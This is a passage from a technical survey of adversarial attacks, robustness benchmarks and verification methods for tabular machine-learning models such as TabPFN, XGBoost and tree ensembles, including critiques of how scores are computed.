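He and colleagues also measured how many columns each attack changes. On the numerical tables, the three L∞ attacks usually changed 80% to 100% of the columns, and DeepFool changed 17% to 80%. The Carlini and Wagner attack changed 5% to 28% of the columns on MiniBooNE, which has 50 columns, and 50% to 74% on smaller tables such as phoneme, which has five.

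He and colleagues conclude that L2 attacks become more selective on wider tables. But 5% to 28% of 50 columns is about 3 to 14 columns, while 50% to 74% of five columns is about 3 or 4. The attack changed at least as many columns on the wider table, and the percentage fell because that table has ten times as many columns.

On the tables with categorical columns, FGSM and BIM changed most of the numerical columns in the neural networks' inputs but almost none of the encoded categorical ones. PGD changed about half of the categorical columns. He et al. attribute the difference to how PGD keeps changes within the budget, which they think helps it handle categories.

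These rates may have a simpler explanation. FGSM moves every column with a non-zero gradient, so its near-zero rate suggests that almost no gradient reaches the categorical columns. PGD's random start moves them anyway. If the software keeps values between 0 and 1, it cancels the roughly half of moves that would leave that range, and the remaining half matches the reported 50%. Most of the remaining changes would be fractions such as 0.2 of a category, which no valid row contains.

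An L∞ attack on a mixed table may therefore have far fewer useful columns than the table's width suggests. The Adult dataset, for example, has 105 encoded columns, but only six are numerical.

To compare the attacks, He and colleagues looked for the budget at which each attack's success rate stops rising. This budget varied so much across models and datasets that they consider direct comparisons between them unsound. They therefore standardized on the most common value for each attack (0.3 for the L∞ attacks and 1 for the other two).

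Some of the reported distances do not fit that standard. On the five-column phoneme table, a change of 0.3 in every column has an L2 size of 0.67, but the FGSM examples against TabTransformer were on average 1.05 from the originals, which requires an L∞ budget of at least 0.47. The reported distances therefore reflect different budgets on different tables, as well as different attacks and models.

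L∞ and L2 attacks differ in strength even at the same ε. On the wine-quality tables, L∞ attacks succeeded at much smaller values of ε than DeepFool, an L2 attack. Part of this apparent advantage comes from the difference in norms, because an L∞ budget of 0.3 across the tables' 11 columns allows a total L2 change of almost 1.

### Tabular foundation models

In June 2025, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* applied the attack from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* to TabPFN version 2 and TabICL. It used the loan, phishing and intensive-care data but left out the botnet and malware data because the models accept at most 500 features. The table gives accuracy on the attacked class before and after the attack at an L2 budget of 0.5, and in parentheses the share of correct predictions that stay correct.

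| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN version 2 | 59.7% → 9.0% (15%) | 97.1% → 25.2% (26%) | 70.7% → 30.8% (44%) |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% (17%) | 96.7% → 20.2% (21%) | 75.5% → 30.5% (40%) |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% (15%) | 97.4% → 16.3% (17%) | 80.4% → 35.7% (44%) |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% (43%) | 95.9% → 48.3% (50%) | 49.3% → 11.0% (22%) |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% (80%) | 93.3% → 56.9% (61%) | 77.6% → 63.6% (82%) |

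Both foundation models are far less robust than STG on all three tables. On loans and intensive care, TabPFN has lower robust accuracy than XGBoost, almost entirely because it is less accurate before the attack. The same share of each model's correct predictions survives. On phishing, TabPFN is more robust than XGBoost by both measures.

STG's scores are close to those from 2024, but they are not an independent confirmation, because the study reused the trained networks from *TabularBench* and has Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy among its authors.

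The budget had less effect on the foundation models than on the older networks. The foundation models' robust accuracy fell somewhat between budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, then levelled off between 0.5 and 1 on loans and phishing. It kept falling only on the intensive-care data. By contrast, STG lost 42 points on phishing between 0.5 and 1 in the earlier sweep.

On phishing, raising the number of search rounds from 50 to 200 more than halved both models' robust accuracy. The level stretch there is therefore at least partly due to the limited search, and doesn't show that the surviving predictions are safe. On loans, extra rounds made no meaningful difference. The attack can't change 19 loan features that the lender controls, and some predictions may depend on these so strongly that a larger budget doesn't help. The sweep also stops at a budget of 1, whereas several of the older networks lost most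 of their remaining accuracy on intensive care between 1 and 5.

Changing the example rows can make these models more robust without retraining them. The study replaced examples with versions attacked at a budget of 0.3, then attacked new rows at a budget of 0.5. On the loan data, this raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. STG reached 81.5% with adversarial training.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version, TabPFN-2.5, along with TabICL and XGBoost, on two datasets of network traffic, CIC-IDS2017 with 75 features and N-BaIoT with 114. Each model received 2,000 labelled rows, and the researchers repeated every test five times. They used L∞ budgets of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on standardised columns.

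Nassiri and colleagues report evasion rates, the share of correctly classified rows whose prediction changes, instead of robust accuracy. In most settings, the attack changed more predictions than random noise with the same budget, which confirms that the direction of the change matters for these models too. But the scores cannot extend the 2025 sweep, because the norm, the datasets and the rules all differ. Across 75 columns, the smallest L∞ budget allows a total L2 change of up to 0.43, and the largest allows up to 4.3. The attacker can also edit every feature freely, and Nassiri and colleagues note that some of the resulting rows may not correspond to possible network traffic.

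How the data is prepared may also affect the result. Nassiri and colleagues removed eight features that could each separate the classes with more than 97% accuracy, because such features may be shortcuts. This is sensible when measuring accuracy. But in the earlier two-class example, one strong column withstood an L∞ attack much better than many weak ones. Removing strong columns could therefore make a model easier to attack, although Nassiri and colleagues did not test this.

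Nassiri and colleagues attacked each model indirectly. They trained a small neural network to imitate the model's outputs, attacked that network, and then tried the changed rows on the original model. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* shows how much the choice of stand-in can matter. Rows designed to fool VIME, an unrelated model, cut TabPFN's accuracy on loans to 9.9%, about as low as a direct attack. On phishing, such rows left TabPFN's accuracy at 90.0%, while a direct attack reduced it to about 25%. A network trained to imitate the target should be a better stand-in than an unrelated model, but a low evasion rate could still mean that the changes failed to transfer.

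## How attack effort, validity rules and exact verification alter the score

The benchmark scores above depend on how hard the attack searched and how it enforced the rules for valid rows. Changing either can move a score by tens of points, even with the same model and perturbation budget. For some models, an exact calculation can replace the search.

### Why gradient attacks fail on discrete and linked columns

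A gradient attack changes every value in a row slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, brings the row back within the perturbation budget if it has gone outside, and repeats. The method is fast because one gradient calculation covers every column, but it needs small changes to produce valid rows.

Whole-number columns often don't allow such steps. In the loan example, a step of 0.02 turns four open accounts into 3.6. Rounding turns them back into four, so an attack that rounds after every step makes no progress in that column. Columns can also be linked, so raising the loan amount without recalculating the instalment makes the row invalid. A penalty for broken rules helps, but its slope may oppose the slope of the model's error and leave the attack stuck among invalid rows.

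An evolutionary search breeds and selects candidate rows without using gradients, so it can close an account or swap a category in one move. However, it needs many candidates. At its standard setting, the search by Simonetto and colleagues creates 10,000 for every row it attacks, which is about 360 for each of the 28 loan features but only 23 for each of the 432 botnet features that the attacker can change.

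The design of a gradient attack also affects measured robustness. On the phishing data, an earlier gradient attack with a penalty for broken rules lowered TabTransformer's accuracy only from 93.6% to 91.9%. The version by Simonetto and colleagues lowered it to 10.9% within the same budget. They also tested their attack with its components removed one at a time. When the attack didn't recalculate linked columns at every step, TabNet's robust accuracy on the loan data rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. When it didn't adjust the step size, TabNet's robust accuracy on the intensive care data rose from 10.2% to 42.3%.

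Gradient and search attacks can't replace each other, because each succeeds on some rows where the other fails. Across all the datasets and models tested, the gradient attack fooled the model on 477 rows where both search attacks failed, and the evolutionary search fooled it on 953 rows where the other two attacks failed.

### What a longer search finds

On the botnet data, gradient attacks found no adversarial examples for any of the five networks. The table shows robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 when Simonetto and colleagues followed the gradient attack with an evolutionary search, using different numbers of search rounds.

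| Data and model | 50 rounds | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, RLN | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| Botnet, VIME | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Botnet, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Phishing, STG | 64.5% | 58.0% | 48.2% | 43.7% |
| Phishing, VIME | 53.8% | 49.5% | 34.7% | 28.5% |
| Phishing, TabNet | 14.0% | 11.0% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
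| Loans, STG | 53.7% | 53.6% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 10.6% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 10.5% |

At the standard 100 rounds, RLN looks almost as robust as STG on the botnet data, so that test could not show whether a model resisted the attack or just took longer to break.

The phishing scores also fall, though less abruptly. STG was still losing accuracy between 200 and 1,000 rounds, so even 43.7% may be too high. The lower rankings change, with TabNet narrowly ahead of RLN (10.8%) and TabTransformer (8.9%) at 100 rounds but last of the five models at 1,000.

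A score that stays flat as the search gets longer is better evidence of robustness than a single score, but it isn't proof. STG's 95.3% on the botnet data means that the attack never fooled it on any row it had classified correctly. TabTransformer also held at 95% as the search got longer, but it fell to 86.5% when the perturbation budget was raised to 5, so the search can find some adversarial examples for it at larger perturbations. No test has found any for STG, which could mean that the model is robust or that the search is too weak to find them.

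### Consistency checks that expose a weak attack

A robust accuracy that rises with the budget is a sign that the attack missed adversarial examples. In the clearest case, STG's score on the loan data rose from 38.5% at a budget of 1 to 48.9% at a budget of 5. Repeated runs varied by well under one point, so chance doesn't explain the rise. On the same data, TabTransformer rose from 2.2% to 7.1% and VIME from 0.3% to 2.2%. TabNet rose from 1.9% to 5.2% on the intensive care data.

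The step size may explain this. The gradient attack takes only ten steps, starting with steps twice as long as the budget, so at a budget of 5 it may repeatedly overshoot nearby valid rows.

An evaluator can correct such scores without running more attacks. Every adversarial example found at the smaller budget is still valid at the larger one, so STG's robust accuracy on loans at a budget of 5 is at most 38.5%. The same reasoning applies to search effort. TabTransformer's score on loans rose from 7.9% at 100 rounds to 10.5% at 1,000, but a model's true robustness does not depend on the length of the search, so the lower figure is the better estimate.

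Passing the test means little, since RLN's botnet scores passed it before the longer search broke the model.

Researchers working on images faced the problem of weak attacks before those working on tabular data. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. Zeng and colleagues credit later suites such as AutoAttack with making evaluations more reliable by combining several strong attacks. The two-stage attack by Simonetto and colleagues applies the same idea to tabular data.

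Running the gradient stage first commits computation to it in advance, and on the botnet data that stage contributes nothing. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats the allocation as an optimization problem. Given a total number of model queries, its procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack brings the largest gain per added query. A tabular benchmark that did this could give more queries to the search where gradients fail. It would still need to report the total number of queries, because a total that suits a table with 28 columns may be far too small for one with 756.

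### Three ways to enforce the rules

An attack can respect validity rules throughout its search, or repair its results at the end. Evaluators can also let it break the rules and discount the invalid rows when they calculate the score.

Simonetto and colleagues derive the validity rules from knowledge of each application and build them into the attack. In the botnet data, for example, the attacker cannot reduce the number of connections, and a packet cannot exceed 1,500 bytes.

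CaFA, an attack that *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses on tabular data, instead learns the relations between columns from the data, as denial constraints that forbid certain combinations of values. CaFA first changes the row with a gradient method. A SAT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, then checks the result, and CaFA adjusts the row if it breaks a rule. Learning rules from data saves expert work, but a combination may be missing from the data only by chance. A false rule learned this way would reject possible attacks and make robust accuracy too high, while a missing rule would make it too low. Wide tables have many more combinations of columns in which chance patterns can appear.

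Repairing a row at the end of an attack can undo the attack. Silva and colleagues measured this with AURORA, their tool for testing tabular models. They used 1,000 rows to attack a CatBoost model (an ensemble of boosted decision trees) that detects network intrusions. Two of the attacks, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, come from image research and need only the model's predicted labels.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack, no rules | Accuracy under attack, rules applied | Time with rules |
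|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 31.2% | 90.1% | 422 seconds |
| HopSkipJump | 18.8% | 57.3% | 196 seconds |
| A2PM | | 11.3% | 0.2 seconds |

For the first two attacks, AURORA rounds whole-number features and restores a single category for each categorical feature only after the attack has finished. A2PM, which is made for tabular data, takes the validity rules as input. Using only the repaired Boundary Attack would have given a robust accuracy of 90%, although valid changes could lower it to 11%. The attacks had no common perturbation budget, but the typical distance was about the same for A2PM (2.05) and Boundary Attack (2.0), so larger changes do not explain the gap.

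The repair also produces an inconsistency. A targeted attack has fewer ways to succeed than an untargeted one because it needs a particular wrong label. But the repaired Boundary Attack changed 10.9% of predictions when targeted and 9.4% when untargeted, which Silva and colleagues note should not happen in theory.

### AURORA's penalty for implausible changes

AURORA also combines its measurements into one score from 0 to 100, with a penalty for implausible changes. It measures the distance between the original and changed rows as the Euclidean distance over the numerical features plus the number of changed entries in the one-hot columns. It then compares this distance with a threshold,

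T = 2C + Σ|median of numerical feature j|,

where C is the number of categorical features. Changing one category alters two entries, so 2C leaves room to change every category. If x is the amount by which the distance exceeds T, AURORA multiplies the attack's success by

- 1 if x = 0
- 1 − 0.9x/T if x is between 0 and T
- T/(20(x − T/2)) if x is greater than T.

An attack's success is given a weight of one tenth at twice the threshold distance, and less at greater distances. The final score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: how often a targeted attack produces its target label, how many predictions change, and how much accuracy the model loses relative to its clean accuracy. The distance penalty applies only to the first two.

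The CatBoost model scored 65 on average across valid attacks and 13 in the worst case, which uses the most effective attack for each component. With the original image attacks, which produced invalid rows, it scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case. The following table breaks down the worst-case scores, and its last column applies the same formula without the penalty.

| Component | Valid attacks | Invalid attacks, with penalty | Invalid attacks, no penalty |
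|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success | 84.5% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Predictions changed | 89.2% | 0.1% | 81.8% |
| Relative loss of accuracy | 88.6% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Score | 13 | 73 | 12 |

The penalty makes the model look robust because AURORA treats the failure to find valid attacks as evidence that none exist. An attacker who may ignore the rules can still do everything a rule-abiding attacker can, so true robustness cannot be higher without the rules. AURORA's score nevertheless rises by 60 points without them, which fails the same kind of consistency check as STG's score on loans. Silva and colleagues warn against taking the 73 and 83 as absolute evaluations, and present them as examples of how a poor test can mislead. But the formula also contributes to the problem. If a user runs only invalid attacks at very large distances, the first two components are close to zero, and the score cannot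 fall much below 67, which is within the 61 to 80 range that AURORA labels "Robust", even if the model gets every changed row wrong.

The threshold has weaknesses of its own. It was about 4.03 in this test, and the two categorical features contributed 4 of that. If the two numerical features are scaled to 0–1, an attacker can move both across their full ranges, a distance of 1.41, without any penalty. Adding a constant to a numerical column also changes the threshold, because it shifts the column's median, even though the size of every edit stays the same. And as Silva and colleagues describe the rule, the extra penalty for an invalid row applies only when the distance already exceeds the threshold. A row that is half one protocol and half another differs from the original in only two entries, so it would avoid the penalty and count in full.

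A simpler flaw of the average across attacks is that a failed attack raises it. ZOO found no adversarial examples, and including it raises the average from about 55 to 65. Robust accuracy depends on whether any attack succeeds, so adding an attack that never succeeds should not change the estimate. The worst-case score avoids this flaw and is more informative than the average when the attacks are valid.

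AURORA's results come from intrusion data that Silva and colleagues cut to four features, two numerical and two categorical, because testing the full table would have taken too much computation. Even then, the repaired Boundary Attack took seven minutes for 1,000 rows.

A better approach would be to discard invalid rows, report how many valid rows each attack produced, and give no robustness score when there are too few. Readers could then tell whether the model withstood valid attacks or the test produced hardly any.

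### Computing the answer for decision trees

A decision tree tests one column at a time, such as whether rescaled income is above 0.30, until it reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. Each leaf therefore covers a box of possible rows. For a single tree, an evaluator can measure the distance from a row to every box with a different prediction and take the smallest distance. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

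Random forests and boosted trees add up the leaf values of many trees, and a change that raises one tree's value can lower another's. Suppose the loan applicant's income is 0.27 on the rescaled column, and a model with two trees predicts repayment when their sum is above zero. The first tree contributes +0.6 if income is above 0.30 and −0.5 otherwise. The second contributes +0.3 if income is at most 0.28 and −0.7 otherwise. The sum is now −0.2. It would be positive only if the trees contributed +0.6 and +0.3, but no income is both above 0.30 and at most 0.28. The highest possible sum is −0.1, so no change in income flips the prediction.

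With 100 trees of 256 leaves each, there are more than 10²⁴⁰ combinations of leaves, and most of them contain conflicts of this kind. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One variable for each question records whether the answer is yes (1) or no (0), and one variable for each leaf records whether the row ends there. The constraints require that

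- answers about the same column agree, so that an income below 0.28 is also below 0.30
- exactly one leaf per tree is active, and it matches the answers on the path to it
- the active leaf values add up to a different prediction.

The solver then minimizes the size of the change, measured in L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 or L∞. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver proves that no solution exists, no adversarial example exists. The program can include other constraints, so an evaluator could add some domain rules directly.

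Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019), Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the exact solver with an attack that needs only the model's predictions. The distances below are average L∞ changes for boosted trees with ordinary training, on columns scaled to 0–1. The leaf counts are the maximum possible for the number and depth of the trees.

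| Data | Features | Trees | Most leaves in total | Change found by attack | Smallest change that works | Exact time per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 256 | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.01 seconds |
| Diabetes | 8 | 20 | 640 | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.06 seconds |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 60 | 15,360 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 4.6 seconds |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 0.152 | 0.057 | 23 seconds |
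| Web spam | 254 | 100 | 25,600 | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 47 seconds |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 76,800 | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 68 minutes |

The attack's estimate of the smallest adversarial change is almost exact on breast cancer but about 35 times too large on web spam. The true distance on web spam averages 0.00076, so at most 7.6% of the tested rows can withstand an L∞ budget of 0.01. The attack's average of 0.027 would suggest that many more do.

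Exact verification time follows the number of leaves much more closely than the number of features. HIGGS has only 28 features but takes 68 minutes per row, so checking 50 rows takes more than two days. The digits have 784 features but take 23 seconds per row because their trees are only four levels deep. None of these runs included domain constraints, so the smallest valid change could be larger than the one found.

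A faster method gives a guaranteed lower limit instead of the exact distance. The simplest version adds up the leaf from each tree that most helps the attack within the budget, ignoring conflicts between the leaves. If that total cannot flip the prediction, the row is safe. In the two-tree example, the total is +0.9, so this version cannot confirm that the row is safe, although it is. Chen and colleagues tighten the limit by combining small groups of trees exactly. On HIGGS, their average limit is 0.0022, close to the true distance of 0.0028, and takes 1.3 seconds per row to compute. On web spam, the limit is 0.0005. Reporting this limit alongside the attack's result would show readers how uncertain the score is.

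Exact distances can also change how much a defence appears to help. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), robust training of the digits model raised the distance found by the attack by a factor of 2.4, while the true smallest distance rose by a factor of 4.9. The attack understated the improvement by about half because it overestimated the undefended model's robustness.

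### What can be verified on wide tables

The newest timings, from July 2025, come from *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025), which tested random forests with depths of 3 to 9 levels and 5 to 125 trees. Verification time grew exponentially, or nearly so, with both depth and number of trees. In a second experiment, with settings tuned for each training method, boosted trees took roughly a tenth as long to verify as random forests. The tuned models also differed in depth and number of trees, so some or all of that difference may come from size rather than training method.

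Gerlach and colleagues used the solver only to check whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed budget, which can be much easier than finding the smallest perturbation that produces one. They also limited each dataset to 10,000 rows, but some training methods still exceeded the 48 hours allowed for training, tuning and verification. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) reports that another exact method also often ran out of time on models with 100 deep trees. In its tests, shallower trees were easier to verify and more robust at similar accuracy.

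Another option is to train a model that is easy to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) prunes forests so that different trees never use nearby thresholds for the same column. Suppose one tree splits income at 0.30 and another at 0.45. With a budget of 0.05, an attacker can move a value within a range 0.10 wide, which is too narrow to reach both thresholds. Changing a column within the budget can then affect at most one tree, so an evaluator can analyse the trees separately and combine the results. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains that this verification takes polynomial time when each tree casts one vote. The pruned forests lose some accuracy but are usually more robust than ordinary ones. The method may suit wide tables, because with more columns available, fewer have to be shared between trees.

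Exact verification is therefore practical for linear models and single trees even with thousands of columns, and for ensembles with hundreds of columns if the trees are few, shallow or trained to be easy to verify. Large ensembles of deep trees can take too long even with 28 columns. Gerlach and colleagues consider exact verification of state-of-the-art neural networks infeasible, so it is unlikely to show whether STG resists every allowed attack on the botnet data.

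### Guarantees against changes to a few columns

Some guarantees depend on how many columns change, regardless of how much their values change, so scaling does not affect them. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the columns into non-overlapping groups, train one small model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A changed column can affect only one model, and one changed vote narrows the gap between the top two labels by at most two. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as the number of changed columns is no more than half the gap, rounded down, with an adjustment for ties.

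Suppose 21 models vote 15 to 6 for default. The attacker can rewrite any four columns without changing the outcome, because at worst the vote becomes 11 to 10. This calculation needs only one prediction from each model, and it also holds if the attacker changed the same columns throughout the training data.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on two tables with numerical targets, counting a prediction as correct if it was within 3°C of the true temperature or within 15% of the true house price.

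| Data | Features | Median number of columns guaranteed | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 128 | 1 | 85.3% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 76.1% |
| House prices | 352 | 1 | 84.6% |
| House prices | 352 | 3 | 65.5% |

The strongest guarantees cover about 3% of the weather columns and 1% of the house-price columns. On house prices, extending the guarantee from one column to three lowers accuracy by 19 points. Splitting the columns into more groups could let more of them change safely, but each model would see fewer columns and lose any information that depends on combinations across groups.

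An earlier method, randomized ablation, repeats the prediction up to 100,000 times, hiding a random set of columns each time. Its guarantees hold only with high probability, and on both tables the median guarantee covered changes to only one column.

Voting works best when many columns carry similar information. If one column decides the label, only the model that receives it will predict well, and the others may outvote it. The guarantee also applies only to ensembles built this way, so a bank could not use it to check an existing XGBoost model and would have to replace that model with one that may be less accurate.

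## Budgets drawn from costs, feature importance and natural variation

Applying a single limit to rescaled columns sets how much change in one column counts as equal to a change in another. On the bank's data, a change of one open account counts as much as a $6,000 change in income, although an applicant may find one of these changes far easier than the other.

*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two columns. Training a model to withstand changes of up to 0.5 in any direction does not cover some possible attacks along the second column. Raising the limit to 0.8 covers them, but the two classes then overlap along the first column and clean accuracy falls. Setting the limit to 0.5 for the first column and 0.8 for the second avoids both problems.

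Researchers have based such limits on the attacker's costs, the importance of each column, closeness to real data and naturally occurring errors.

### What a change costs

Kireev and colleagues replace the distance with a cost, c(x, x′). The attacker may make any feasible change for which

c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where ε is now an amount of money. In their experiments, the total is the sum of the costs of the changed columns. Raising a value can cost more than lowering it, and a change of category has a price like any other change.

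The table applies their price list for home-loan applications to edits that the bank's applicant might make, and shows how much an edit's cost and distance can differ.

| Edit | L2 distance on 0–1 columns | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apply on a different weekday | 1.41 | $0.10 |
| Add a work phone number | 1 | $10 |
| Temporarily take ownership of a car | 1 | $100 |
| Raise income by $6,000 | 0.05 | $6,000 |

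An L2 budget of 0.5 allows only the income edit, which is by far the most expensive of the four. A budget of $200 allows the other three edits together.

Some of the prices come from darknet markets, where a SIM card cost about $10 and a payment card about $20. Others are guesses, such as $1,000 for a forged diploma. For credit scores, Kireev and colleagues model "piggybacking", in which someone pays a person with a good rating to share a credit account. They assume that each round costs $10,000 and halves the distance to the top score of 1, so

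cost = $10,000 × log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)).

Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

They tested three datasets. As a baseline, they trained models with every editable column set to zero, so attacks on those columns have no effect.

| Data | Rows | Clean accuracy, all columns | Clean and robust accuracy, editable columns zeroed |
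|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts (bot or human) | 3,400 | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Card transactions (fraud or not) | 600,000 | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Home loans (repay or default) | 300,000 | 68.0% | 55.6% |

On the Twitter data, dropping the editable columns lowers the score by only 0.2 points, so a defender hardly needs to choose a budget. On the home loans data, dropping them lowers it by over 12 points, and always guessing the same class would score 50%.

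In the card data, the attacker can change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20. Averaged over three models, the attack succeeded on 45.3% of correctly classified rows with a budget of $10 and 56.6% with $30. With these prices, robust accuracy can change at only seven budgets, from $0.10 to $20.30. Any budget from $0.30 to $19.99 permits the same edits, so testing the model at $1, $3 and $10 gives no more information than testing it at one of them.

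All three edits together cost $20.30, so a $30 budget is effectively unlimited. Yet the reported success rate with no limit is higher, at 68.2%. If that figure is right, the search at $30 missed some adversarial examples.

### What the attacker gains

An attack may be affordable but not worth making. Kireev and colleagues define its utility as the gain minus the cost, and assume that the attacker proceeds only if the utility is at least τ. If the attacker cannot change the gain g(x), each row has its own cost budget:

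c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ.

Suppose the bank's applicant never intends to repay the $15,000 loan and wants a profit of at least $10,000. The applicant can then spend up to $5,000 on the attack. An applicant who requests $8,000 and wants the same profit has no reason to attack.

Counting the attacker's gains as well as costs can change the result considerably. On the Twitter data, the attack succeeded on 87.0% of rows with no cost limit and 80.2% with a budget of $1,000, but it succeeded without making a loss on only 21.6%. On the card data, 56.2% of attacks at least broke even, about the same share as succeeded with a budget of $30.

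The Twitter figure depends on the rough assumption that each follower is worth one dollar, so the gain equals the account's number of followers. For home loans, the gain is the entire loan, and successful attacks bring an average profit of $400,000 to $600,000. Counting the entire loan as gain is reasonable for an applicant who disappears with the money, but it greatly overstates the gain for one who exaggerates their income and then repays the loan.

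A wrong estimate can also weaken a defence. Models trained against a budget of $10 remained profitable targets for attackers who could spend $1,000. On the home loans, some models trained with the same cost limit for every row gave profit-seeking attackers more profit than undefended models did. Training with a separate limit for each row, based on its gain, improved robustness against both kinds of attacker.

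Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that resists an attack at a low cost also resists it at a higher one. But they acknowledge that their defences rely on good estimates of the attacker's aims, costs, budget and gains. In the botnet data used in earlier benchmarks, the attacker can change 432 features, and the defender would have to estimate a cost for each.

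### Different limits for different columns

Erdemir and colleagues compute the limits from data instead. They require

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε,

where Ω is a matrix of weights. If each column has its own weight ω, that column can change by at most ε/ω, so doubling the weight halves the limit. They base the weights on each column's correlation with the label, on Shapley values (estimates of how much each column contributes to a prediction), or on the covariance of the columns. A fourth option is a mask that restricts the changes to selected features.

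The covariance version uses the Mahalanobis distance,

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix. This distance is smaller for changes that follow the usual pattern in the data. In the German Credit dataset, for example, the loan amount and the repayment period have a correlation of 0.62. On standardised columns, raising both by 0.5 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.56. Raising one and lowering the other gives 1.15, because large loans rarely have short repayment periods. The L2 distance is 0.71 in both cases.

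Erdemir and colleagues used these limits in adversarial training, then tested the models with separate attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that each model resisted. The covariance comes from the class that the attacker wants to imitate. Both kinds of adversarial training use perturbations with about the same average L2 norm.

| Data | Average change in training | Ordinary training | Equal limits | Covariance limits |
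|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 6.7 | 73.0% | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| Malware | 25 | 73.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Credit | 0.5 | 60.0% | 68.0% | 69.8% |
| Spam | 0.3 | 17.5% | 58.3% | 67.9% |
| Spam | 0.7 | 17.5% | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| Spam | 1 | 17.5% | 87.3% | 92.5% |

The benefit is clearest on spam, although equal limits did slightly better there at 0.7. The credit result is weak evidence. Only 155 applications were attacked, so a lead of 1.8 points is about three applications. The credit models' clean accuracy was also no more than 70%, about what a model would get by rating every applicant a good risk.

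Training with the covariance limits also made the model more robust to ordinary L2 attacks on the spam data. With an average training change of 0.3 and an attack budget of 0.5, the model resisted 61.8% of attacks, compared with 30.5% after training with equal limits. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from testing the model on the kind of attack it was trained against.

Covariance limits are harder to use on wide tables. A table with more columns than rows, such as the malware data in *TabularBench*, has a sample covariance matrix with no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance needs a further assumption. Near-duplicate columns cause a similar problem, because even a tiny change in the difference between them counts as very large.

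The shape of the perturbation limit can also change the guarantee for the same model. At ε = 0.3, Erdemir and colleagues certified 35% of spam rows for one network under equal limits and 80% under covariance limits. The higher figure does not show that the network is safer, because the two figures cover different sets of changes, although Erdemir and colleagues take the larger margins as a sign of a tighter guarantee.

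Importance can also point in opposite directions. LowProFool, an attack that Ballet and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures a change by

√(Σ(vⱼδⱼ)²),

where vⱼ is the importance of column j, such as its correlation with the label. If income has an importance of 0.5 and the number of accounts 0.1, the accounts column can change five times as much for the same measured size. The idea is that an expert who checks an application will look hardest at the important columns. Erdemir and colleagues give important columns larger limits, which makes sense if attackers prefer the columns that affect the prediction most. Importance alone cannot settle which rule is right, because it measures neither what inspectors notice nor what attackers can change.

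*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), the attack with learned database rules described earlier, limits the change in each numerical column to a share of that column's range, so it needs no costs or importance scores to set the limit. It then tries to change as few columns as possible by repeating the attack and freezing the least useful column each time. The standard limit is 1/30, which for the bank allows changes of $4,000 in income and $1,333 in the loan. The number of accounts cannot change, because a difference of one account is 1/20 of that column's range and exceeds the limit. The limit does not apply to categories, so the applicant can change the loan's purpose, which counts as one changed column.

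Ben-Tov and colleagues report that CaFA changes fewer columns, and by smaller amounts, than earlier attacks. That comparison partly reflects the settings, because they gave the rival gradient attacks an L∞ limit of 100, which barely restricts them. They also run at most 30 rounds, which is enough to freeze nearly every column in their tables of 10 to 13 features but would leave more than 700 of the botnet data's 756 features free to change.

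### Staying close to real data

An attacker may also need the changed row to look ordinary. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a code of 8 or 16 numbers and rebuilds the row from it. The attack changes the code instead of the row. Because the network has learned to build rows like those in the training data, the rebuilt row tends to keep the usual relations between columns.

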